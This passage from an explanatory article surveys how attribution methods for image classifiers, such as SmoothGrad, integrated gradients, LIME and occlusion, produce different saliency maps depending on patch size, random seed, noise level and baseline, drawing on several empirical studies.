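# How saliency and attribution maps depend on resolution, smoothing and baseline choices

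## What an attribution map is and what must be chosen to draw one

An attribution map (or saliency map) is an array of scores, one per pixel or region of an image, meant to show what a vision model's output depended on. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap over the image. One use is to check whether a model that labels images correctly relies on a spurious cue, such as a background or watermark that happens to accompany the label in the training images.

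The models in question here are image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers $x$, usually a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and returns one number for every class it was built to recognize. The number for class $c$ is the class score $S_c(x)$, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c}/\sum_k e^{S_k}$. "Class score" can therefore mean the number before this step or after it, and the two give different maps. Differentiating the probability gives

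$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right),$$

so a pixel can matter to the probability of "dog" only because it lowers the score of "cat". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with the score before the softmax for this reason when they generated images typical of a class.

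They also stated the task of an attribution map, which is to rank the pixels of a given image by their influence on a given class score. Even for a linear model, $S_c = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, "influence" has two possible meanings. It could be $w_i$, the amount the score changes per unit of change in the pixel, or $w_i x_i$, the amount the pixel adds to the total. Influence is harder to define for a deep network, because the rate of change depends on where one measures it and the effect of one pixel depends on the others.

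### Seven methods and their settings

The plain gradient generalizes $w_i$. It is the slope of the class score at the image, $M_c(x) = \partial S_c(x)/\partial x$, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), an experimental study of how much maps depend on their settings, counts the gradient among the methods that in principle have nothing to tune. Simonyan and colleagues still made a choice that altered their maps when they averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored copies of the image.

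Gradient times input generalizes the other meaning, with the score $x_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$. It has no explicit setting either, but the image file's colour encoding acts as a hidden one, because a pixel stored as 0 always scores 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, the map can never highlight the ball, even when the classifier correctly recognizes it. Many pipelines first subtract the average colour of the training images, so the pixels that always score 0 are near mid-grey instead of black.

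SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x+\epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues developed their method because gradients can fluctuate at scales too small to see. They moved one image along a short line to an end point that a person could not distinguish from the original. The classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply. The method requires the user to choose the noise level $\sigma$, often as a share of the range of pixel values, and the sample count $n$. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues favoured 10 to 20 per cent noise and noticed little change beyond 50 samples.

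Integrated gradients deals with a different weakness of the gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 and goes flat at $x=1$. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Their remedy is to add up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the real one:

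$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big((1-t)\,x' + t\,x\big)\,dt, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here $F$ is the model's output for the class, $g_i$ is its slope with respect to pixel value $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The scores sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. The user must choose the baseline, commonly a black image, and the number of points at which to evaluate the slope. Sundararajan and colleagues put that number at 20 to 300.

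Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. In the sliding-patch version, the score at a position is $f(x)-f(\bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the image with a square patch over that position. The user chooses the patch's side length, its fill value (typically grey or black) and the stride, which is the distance the patch moves between measurements. The patch size and stride determine the size of the map's grid. On a 224-pixel image, a 29-pixel patch with a stride of 3 gives a grid of 66 by 66 scores and requires 4,356 runs of the classifier. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

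LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also hides parts of the image, but many at a time and in random combinations. It first cuts the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then greys out random subsets of them and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, choosing the coefficients $\phi$ that minimize

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z)-\phi_0-\sum_k \phi_k z_k\Big)^2.$$

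Here $z_k$ is 1 if superpixel $k$ is visible and 0 if not, $x_z$ is the image with only the selected superpixels visible, and the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. Some versions add a penalty for complexity. Every pixel in superpixel $k$ receives the score $\phi_k$. The settings are the number of superpixels, the number of copies, the fill value, the weighting and the random seed. The seed matters because the copies are a tiny sample of the possible combinations. Bansal and colleagues ran LIME with 50 superpixels, which give about $10^{15}$ combinations, and used 500 or 1,000 copies.

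Grad-CAM stops partway back through the network. A convolutional network computes stacks of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map $A^k$ by the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ (before the softmax) over its $Z$ cells, and add them up:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

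In Grad-CAM, the user chooses which layer to map. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, which in the VGG network they used has a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Interpolation enlarges this grid to the size of the image, which is partly why Grad-CAM pictures show smooth blobs.

Drawing an attribution map also requires choosing which class score to explain, and this choice can differ between methods in a single comparison. Bansal and colleagues' formulas use the score before the softmax for the gradient and SmoothGrad, and the probability for integrated gradients and the sliding patch.

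### From scores to a picture

Drawing the map still requires turning the array into colours, and Smilkov and colleagues found that this step can greatly affect the impression a map gives.

The first choice is whether to keep the gradient's sign or take its absolute value. On handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign is worth showing because a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values. They suggest that the sign there depends on context, since a ball gives a negative gradient if it is dark on a bright background and a positive one if it is white on a dark background. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, so it also matters whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. If a pixel's gradient is $+1$ in half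 the copies and $-1$ in the other half, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 1.

Colour channels raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute gradient among the red, green and blue channels. A pixel with gradients of $+3$, $-3$ and $0$ scores 3 by that rule. Summing the channels would give 0, and summing their absolute values would give 6.

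A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and if the colour scale includes them, the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. On a 224×224 image, this makes the top 500 or so pixels indistinguishable, which matters little for viewing the map but more for finding the highest-ranked pixel.

The last step is to normalize the scores. Bansal and colleagues divide most of their maps by the largest absolute value, so that scores lie between $-1$ and $1$. After normalization, an image in which no pixel matters much can produce as vivid a map as one in which a few pixels determine the output. The sum of the scores also loses its meaning, so the map no longer satisfies completeness.

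### Comparing two maps

To measure how far a setting changes a map, researchers need a number for the similarity of two maps. Spearman rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and correlates the two orderings, with 1 for the same order and $-1$ for the reverse. SSIM, the structural similarity index, slides a small window over both maps and compares local averages $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ (these $\sigma$s have nothing to do with SmoothGrad's noise level):

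$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}.$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. Bansal and colleagues add a third measure, the correlation between histograms of edge directions in the two maps.

Measures of how similar two maps are can disagree badly. If a bright blob holds the top 5 per cent of scores in a map and everything else is close to zero, shuffling the faint scores at random hardly changes the picture. SSIM stays near 1 if those scores are small enough relative to the constants in its formula. The rank correlation drops to about 0.14, because it gives the order of the faint pixels the same weight as the order of the bright ones. Squaring every score in a map of positive values preserves the ranking but makes the picture look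 quite different.

Both measures are valid, but a high value on only one of them is weak evidence that a map is stable. Bansal and colleagues report that SmoothGrad maps looked steady as the sample count grew but still differed pixel by pixel. Their LIME maps scored high on the edge-direction measure even when the random seed changed. They attribute this to the superpixels, whose outlines impose the same edges on every map regardless of the scores inside them.

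### Why a map changes

A map may change because the model's output changed, because the new setting measures something different about the same output, or because the method introduced an artefact.

When a map changes, the easiest cause to detect is a change in the model's output. Cropping an image, adding noise to it or retraining the network can all alter the class score $S_c$, and the map should then change too. Comparing class scores before comparing maps catches much of this. When an experimenter varies only the baseline or the patch size, the model and its output for the original image stay fixed, so a changed output can't explain a changed map.

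*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), gives a two-input example in which changing the baseline changes the question being answered. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and let the input be $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients from the baseline $(0,0)$ gives each input a score of ½. From the baseline $(1,0)$ it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ differs between baseline and input. Both results are correct for the baseline used. Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods disagree under different choices, the disagreement is due to the choices and is not evidence about the model.

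The clearest artefact is the difference between LIME maps made with different random seeds. Both runs estimate the same regression, so the difference is sampling error, and using more altered copies of the image would shrink it. More computation does not remove every artefact, though. A photograph with a grey square in the middle is out of distribution, and as Sundararajan and colleagues note for altered images in general, the score may fall simply because the network was not trained on anything like it. They could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish artefacts of the altered data from faults in the model or the attribution method.

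Some settings, such as the noise level used for smoothing, fall in between. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed gradients over noise gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the classifier, so strictly speaking, changing the noise level changes the question. But a user who wants the answer for 10 per cent noise would almost certainly also care about the answer for 20. It is also not known that the unsmoothed map is the defective one. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient may be central to how the network decides.

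These choices matter to someone looking for a spurious cue, a use of Grad-CAM that Selvaraju and colleagues list under the name of dataset bias. In one image of a cabbage butterfly from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients gives high scores to the leaf as well as the insect. If the classifier relies on leaves, the remedy is to collect photographs of butterflies on other backgrounds and retrain. If the leaf scores highly mainly because it is bright and the baseline was black, retraining would be wasted effort, and another baseline might remove the leaf from the map without any change to the model.

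An attribution map can also miss something the classifier relies on. Gradient times input gives a score of zero to a black marker in the corner of a medical scan, stored as 0, however heavily the classifier relies on it. Smoothing can also hide differences between models. Bansal and colleagues found that it made the maps of an ordinary classifier look more like those of a robust classifier, one trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input.

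*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, has an example in which the choice of method alone would decide an auditor's conclusion. The VGG-16 network classifies a photograph of a dog with a copy of the book as "greyhound", with a probability of 35 per cent. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. An auditor who drew only the Grad-CAM map would suspect that the model relied on a spurious cue, and one who drew only the gradient map would probably pass the model. Molnar cannot tell which auditor would be right, because there is no ground truth to check the maps against.

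## Changing one setting at a time: the 2020 test of seven methods

Bansal and colleagues measured how much a map changes when only one setting changes. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs, drawn at random from those that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. The classifiers were ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and robust versions of the same two networks. The robust versions are less accurate on ImageNet's validation images. The robust GoogLeNet labels 51 per cent of them correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the ordinary one, and the robust ResNet-50 labels 56 per cent correctly, compared with 76 per cent.

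The seven methods are those described above, except that Meaningful Perturbation replaces Grad-CAM. For each image, the researchers drew a reference map, usually at the method's default setting. They then changed that setting, drew the map again and compared the two maps by SSIM, rank correlation and edge directions.

They also scored the maps for accuracy in three ways. Localization error measures how badly a map picks out the main object in the photograph. The deletion score tracks the class probability as a program blanks the pixels from highest-scored to lowest, and the insertion score tracks it as the program restores them in the same order to a blank image. None of these measures is ground truth. If a classifier relies on the background, a correct map will do badly on localization, and the deletion and insertion scores depend on the value used to fill blanked pixels.

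### Patch size

Bansal and colleagues tested how patch size affects the sliding-patch method by placing a tennis ball on a blank 224-pixel image, once at 19 pixels across and once at 84. They ran patches with sides of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels over both versions. The three smallest patches gave blank maps for the large ball. For the small ball, the map showed a red square that grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball.

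The maps are blank because a 29-pixel patch hides only about 15 per cent of the large ball, and the rest still looks like a tennis ball. Measuring the effect as a change in probability makes it even harder to see. At the probability of 0.998 that Bansal and colleagues report, the log-odds of the class are $\ln(0.998/0.002) \approx 6.2$. If the patch reduced the log-odds by 2, the probability would fall only to 0.985, and a difference of 0.013 is invisible on a colour scale that runs from $-1$ to $1$. A blank map therefore means that the classifier can do without any single patch-sized piece of the ball, but it may still rely entirely on the ball as a whole.

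The square is oversized because a patch of side $p$ overlaps an object of width $b$ from $b+p-1$ positions along each axis. For the small ball, that is 23 positions with the 5-pixel patch and 71 with the 53-pixel patch. The region is square because the patch is square. A second, smaller effect enlarges everything in the 53-pixel patch's map by nearly 30 per cent. The patch never leaves the image, so its centres cover only the middle of the image, and the software stretches their 58-by-58 grid of scores over all 224 pixels.

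So the right patch size depends on the size of the object, or of whatever else the classifier relies on, which the user doesn't know in advance. In one photograph of a large white fence, even the 53-pixel patch hardly changed the probability. Across all the photographs, the mean SSIM between the 29-pixel map and the maps for the other four patch sizes was 0.62 for GoogLeNet and 0.82 for ResNet. The ResNet figure may overstate the similarity, because Bansal and colleagues did not rescale these maps to their full range, and SSIM scores two nearly blank maps as similar.

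Changing the patch size by one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, changed the maps little, with a mean SSIM of 0.92 for GoogLeNet and 0.96 for ResNet. The localization error varied far more. Its standard deviation across the three patch sizes was 0.09 for GoogLeNet, around a mean of 0.35, and 0.12 for ResNet, around a mean of 0.46. These deviations are about a quarter of the means, although Bansal and colleagues' text says about 10 per cent. A likely reason for the variation is that researchers usually score localization as hit or miss, according to whether a box drawn around the high-scoring region overlaps the object enough, so a slight change in the map can turn a hit into a miss. If Bansal and colleagues scored it this way, between a sixth and a quarter of the images switched between hit and miss, and much of the apparent instability would come from the threshold in the accuracy measure.

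Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, found the same trade-off on satellite radar images of floods, using a network that marks each pixel as water or background. They tested patches of 8, 32 and 128 pixels on 512-pixel images. Smaller patches gave smaller scores, while the largest patches combined a narrow river and its banks into one score, which made it impossible to separate their contributions. Superpixels that followed the river's outline reduced this mixing.

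### LIME's seed and its superpixels

Changing LIME's random seed changed the maps more than varying the patch size across its whole range did. With 50 superpixels, the mean SSIM between the map for one seed and the maps for four other seeds was 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet.

This result is probably less serious than it sounds for a user who only wants to know the leading regions. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a test in which LIME ran ten times on each of 100 images, with the same superpixels every time. The rankings of the ten strongest superpixels agreed well, with a Kendall's W of 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings. The two results are compatible because SSIM also reflects changes in the dozens of weaker superpixels.

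The number of superpixels has a more systematic effect. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) shows that LIME maps become more confused as the number rises from 50 to 200, because the classifier's outputs on the altered copies vary less. If LIME hides each of $k$ equal superpixels with probability ½, the hidden share of the image averages 50 per cent with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, which is 7 percentage points for 50 superpixels and 3.5 for 200. With many superpixels, then, practically every copy is missing about half the image. If the classifier can't recognize the object in that state, the regression has almost no variation to fit.

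Too few copies also cause problems. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested more than 300 combinations of settings for methods that hide parts of the image. Their score is the average class probability when they remove the lowest-rated pixels first, minus the average when they remove the highest-rated pixels first. With about 49 segments, LIME scored 6.8 per cent on 50 random copies, 24.1 on 400 and 25.8 on several thousand. The low score with 50 copies is expected, because a regression with 49 coefficients and a constant has as many unknowns as data points.

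Pihlgren and Främling also found that how one cuts up the image and samples the copies matters more than the formula for turning outputs into scores. That formula usually distinguishes one named method from another, so a published comparison of two methods in their original form may largely compare their default settings.

### Meaningful Perturbation

The methods so far hide regions that the user or a segmentation program has fixed beforehand. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead search for the region. Their method looks for the smallest area that, once blurred, destroys the classification. It gives each pixel a mask value $m$ between 0 (left alone) and 1 (fully blurred), and in Bansal and colleagues' notation it minimizes

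$$\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + f\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot z\big),$$

where $z$ is a blurred copy of the image $x$, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $f$ is the class probability. The first term keeps the blurred area small. The second, total variation, penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The search starts from some initial mask and improves it step by step, and the final mask is the attribution map. To stop it from finding specks that fool the classifier without removing the object, the method works on a coarse mask that it enlarges at every step, and averages over small shifts of the image.

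This leaves the user with many settings, and Bansal and colleagues varied three of them.

The number of steps matters because the search may never settle. Fong and Vedaldi's default is 300 steps. On a photograph of a studio couch, the mask for the ordinary ResNet looked stable at step 209, noisy at 289, 309 and 319, stable again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449. The mask for the robust ResNet settled within about ten steps.

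Raising the blur radius from 5 to 30 made the maps more scattered for the ordinary ResNet but smoother and more compact for the robust one. A plausible reason is that a heavier blur removes more detail per unit of mask, so the search can lower the probability while hiding less. Small scattered changes easily change the output of an ordinary classifier, so its smallest effective mask may be a few specks. Bansal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

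The third setting is the random seed. Fong and Vedaldi's procedure does not need one because it starts from a circular blur just large enough to suppress the class. Bansal and colleagues argue that a circle suits ImageNet, where the object is usually in the centre of the picture, but may not suit other images. Starting from random masks removes that bias but makes the map depend on the seed. The mean SSIM between maps made with different seeds was 0.74 for GoogLeNet and 0.72 for ResNet. For one photograph it was 0.0008, so the maps had almost no structure in common.

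### Averages over a dataset

Papers usually report a method's accuracy as one average over a dataset, and that average can stay the same even when every map changes. Bansal and colleagues' data allow accuracy to be calculated both as a dataset average and for each map.

For a single image, the insertion score of a LIME map has a standard deviation of about 0.04 across seeds. The average score over all 1,735 images varies much less, because a new seed raises the score of some images and lowers that of others, so the changes mostly cancel. If the changes are independent, the standard deviation of the average is $0.04/\sqrt{1735}$, or about 0.001. Someone who read only the average would conclude that the seed is harmless, even though it affects the scores of individual images.

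Bansal and colleagues report that the number of superpixels moved LIME's insertion score 130.5 times as much as the seed did. For Meaningful Perturbation, the blur radius moved the score 16.6 times as much as the seed, and the number of steps 74 times as much. All three ratios come from dataset averages. Changing the number of superpixels tends to shift most images' scores in the same direction, so the effect remains in the average, whereas the effect of the seed nearly cancels out. The ratio for a single map can't be close to 130. An insertion score lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't be much above 0.5, which is about 12 times the 0.04 that the seed causes. The ratios are therefore a good guide for choosing benchmark defaults, but of little use to a doctor with one scan.

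### Robust classifiers and smoothed maps

Robust classifiers have visibly cleaner gradients. For a photograph of a goblet, the robust network's gradient shows the goblet's outline, while an ordinary network's gradient shows mostly noise. When Bansal and colleagues added faint random noise to the photographs, the rank correlation between the gradients before and after was about 36 times as high for the robust networks. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average must have been below 0.03, so a little noise almost completely changed the ranking of pixels in their gradients.

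The table gives the mean SSIM after a change of setting. Its last column has the lowest value for any single photograph with the ordinary ResNet.

| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet | Robust ResNet | Lowest, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 samples to 100–800 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
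| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Patch side: 29 pixels to 5–53 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Patch side: 53 pixels to 52 or 54 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation both use gradients, and with a robust classifier their maps barely change when a setting is changed. This advantage does not extend to the methods that cover whole regions. When the patch size changed a lot, the robust ResNet's maps were less steady than the ordinary one's. LIME maps were steadier for robust networks by SSIM, but not consistently by the other two measures. Bansal and colleagues suggest that robust training protects a network against small changes to many pixels, but not against the removal of a whole patch or superpixel.

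Bansal and colleagues compared the ordinary ResNet's SmoothGrad maps with the robust ResNet's plain gradients to measure how much smoothing makes an ordinary network's maps look like a robust one's. The mean SSIM between the two increased by a factor of up to 1.4 as the number of samples rose from 0 to 800. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, raised the mean SSIM from 0.239 to 0.377.

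It isn't clear how much of this similarity is misleading. Averaging removes pixel-scale fluctuation, and both networks may depend on the coarse outline that remains. Alternatively, SSIM may rise between almost any two maps once the fine noise is gone. Comparing the smoothed maps with the robust network's gradients for a different photograph would help separate these possibilities, but the study doesn't include that comparison. It does support the narrower claim that smoothed maps are poor evidence for telling these two networks apart.

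### Retraining the same network

The size of these changes can be compared with that of changes from using a different network. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of the training images, and all reached between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent accuracy.

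For each photograph, Woerl and colleagues divided the size of the average map by the size of the typical deviation from it. If this ratio $r$ is below 1, the part specific to one copy is larger than the part that all the copies share. The ratio was 0.59 for the plain gradient, 0.70 for integrated gradients, 1.00 for LIME and 2.36 for Grad-CAM at the last layers. The cosine similarity between the maps of two copies, which is 1 for the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones, is roughly $r^2/(1+r^2)$. That gives about 0.26 for the gradient, 0.33 for integrated gradients, 0.50 for LIME and 0.85 for Grad-CAM. In a separate set of networks, holding the starting weights fixed raised the gradient's ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so randomness during training also contributes to the differences between maps.

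These numbers can't be compared directly with Bansal and colleagues' SSIM values, because the measures, images and networks all differ, but the order of magnitude is still informative. For LIME, a new seed on the same network and a new network of the same design both change the map substantially, so one can't tell from two different LIME maps alone whether the models differ.

Whether the retraining result counts against the maps depends on their purpose. Each copy's map may be correct for that copy, and someone auditing one deployed model should want the maps to show differences between copies. Woerl and colleagues instead consider a researcher who trains a classifier on tissue samples to learn which features predict the course of a disease. For that researcher, differences between equally accurate copies are noise. Averaging the maps of 30 networks raises the ratio about 5.5-fold, but requires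 training all 30.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 sweep on vision models of 2025 or 2026. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) varies one setting at a time on 1,000 ImageNet images, but only for the method it introduces. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in breadth, a benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks. Most of these networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate every patch to the others. Rankings of methods from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to the transformers.

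Nishankar and colleagues blame inconsistent settings for many of the conflicting findings in earlier studies, so they hold the settings fixed. This makes the networks comparable but does not show whether another patch size or sample count would have ranked the methods differently. The figures for GoogLeNet (2014) and ResNet-50 (2015) are a poor basis for predicting how steady a transformer's maps would be, since the two networks differed by 0.2 in SSIM under the same changes of patch size.

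## Integrated gradients from black, blurred and random baselines

Integrated gradients has a firmer theoretical basis than most attribution methods. Sundararajan and colleagues found no reliable experiment for testing attribution methods, so they listed properties that any such method should have and looked for a formula that satisfied them. These axioms determine almost everything about the formula except the baseline.

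### The axioms

In this section, an attribution method takes a model $F$, an image $x$ and a baseline $x'$, and returns a score for each input value.

- *Sensitivity*: if the image and the baseline differ in only one value and the model's outputs for them differ, that value gets a non-zero score.
- *Dummy*: a value on which $F$ does not depend gets a score of zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that return the same output for every input get the same scores.
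- *Linearity*: the scores for $aF_1+bF_2$ are $a$ times the scores for $F_1$ plus $b$ times the scores for $F_2$.
- *Completeness*: the scores sum to $F(x)-F(x')$.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two values never changes $F$, and the two are equal in the image and equal in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity wherever the function has gone flat. Implementation invariance excludes other methods. Take two tiny networks, adapted from an example by Sundararajan and colleagues:

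$$f=\max(0,\;x_1-1-x_2),\qquad g=\max(0,\;\max(0,x_1-1)-x_2).$$

For non-negative inputs, $f$ and $g$ are the same function. At $(3,1)$ both return 1, and integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT, which passes finite differences instead of slopes back through the layers, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. SmoothGrad does satisfy implementation invariance, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes.

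The proof that integrated gradients satisfies completeness takes two lines. The first is the chain rule along the straight line from baseline to image, and the second integrates it from $t=0$ to $t=1$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,g_i\big(x'+t(x-x')\big),$$

$$F(x)-F(x')=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt=\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x).$$

Here $g_i$ is again the slope of $F$ with respect to value $i$. The same argument works for any smooth path between the two images, so each path defines its own complete attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues use a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to show that these path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path whose method also satisfies symmetry.

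The restriction to a single path matters because an average over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives the whole score of 1 to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

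### The axioms leave the baseline free

Nothing in the proof of completeness depends on which image $x'$ is. Sensitivity applies to every baseline, and symmetry places no condition on the scores when the baseline gives the two inputs different values. The earlier example of the product function, $f=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, shows how much freedom this leaves. From a baseline $(a,b)$, the integrals come to

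$$\mathrm{IG}_1=\tfrac12(1-a)(1+b),\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=\tfrac12(1-b)(1+a).$$

| Baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 1 each time because the function is zero at all three baselines. Sliding the baseline along the two axes between 0 and 1 gives every division of credit from all for $x_1$ to all for $x_2$, and none of these divisions breaks an axiom.

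Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the class score at the baseline is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself rather than its difference from the baseline's score. Every baseline in the table passes that check. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, since its own features may otherwise show up in the map. They warn that a photograph altered by a tiny adversarial change can have a zero score for a class and still be full of content. In their view, a black image and an image of pure noise both meet the second requirement, but they lean towards black for its visual effect, since it may show edges more cleanly.

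Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That preference cannot decide between two baselines for integrated gradients, because both maps satisfy the same axioms.

### Why black pixels score zero

Each score is the product of $x_i-x'_i$ and an average slope. If the baseline and the pixel are both black, the first factor is zero, so the score is zero however steep the slope.

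Suppose a model detects a bright pixel next to a dark one, with $F=x_2(1-x_1)$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The image is $(0,1)$, so $F=1$, and both pixels are necessary. With a black baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients assigns an attribution of 0 to the dark pixel and 1 to the bright one. A white baseline $(1,1)$ reverses these values, although the model outputs 0 for both baselines. A grey baseline $(½,½)$ gives each pixel ⅜, for a total of ¾, because the model outputs ¼ for the grey image.

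Integrated gradients correctly gives no credit to a pixel that has the baseline's colour, because the user's choice of baseline defines that colour as missing. This is a problem with a black baseline because objects can be black too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates the problem with a medical record. A model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's blood sugar is 0. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets no score, although a reading of 0 would be fatal.

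### What each baseline treats as missing

Sturmfels and colleagues computed maps for Inception V4, a convolutional network with over 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, using 500 points on each path. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale, and the map for a goldfinch highlighted the green background. A baseline of any other constant colour similarly misses the parts of an object that are that colour, so they examined other kinds of baseline.

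The maximum distance baseline replaces each pixel value with the lowest or highest valid value, whichever is farther away, so no pixel can match its baseline. But dark areas become bright and bright areas dark, so the result resembles a high-contrast negative of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues object that this does not represent missing information, because it contains a lot of information about the original.

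A blurred baseline, an idea from Fong and Vedaldi, treats fine detail as missing. It matches how people imagine an image with its information removed, and it needs no special colour, but it favours edges and texture. In the middle of an evenly coloured area, the blurred value equals the original value, so the score is zero, for the same reason that black pixels score zero from a black baseline. A plain white mug might get an outline and nothing inside. The width of the blur must also be chosen, and a wider blur shrinks the zero-score area towards the middle of the object.

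The uniform baseline draws every pixel value at random from the valid range, so it represents missing information as not knowing the value. It has no bias towards a colour or towards edges, but in any single draw some baseline values happen to fall close to the image's own values, which then get little attribution. For a value well inside the range, the chance that its baseline value falls within 5 per cent of the range on either side is about one in ten. A new draw changes which values are affected.

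The Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the image, with a standard deviation that the user picks. This removes each pixel's exact value but keeps its approximate value. If the noise is weak, the classifier gives the baseline nearly the same class score as the image, so by completeness the attributions sum to nearly zero. If the noise is very strong and the result is clipped to the valid range, the baseline approaches the uniform one.

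The last option is to use photographs from the training set as baselines and average the maps. This treats a pixel's value as missing when it is replaced with one found at the same position in another real photograph. This seems the most natural definition of the six, but the images along each path are blends of two photographs, and the network never saw such blends in training. Sturmfels and colleagues concede that the intermediate images of integrated gradients generally lie outside the training distribution.

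### Expected gradients

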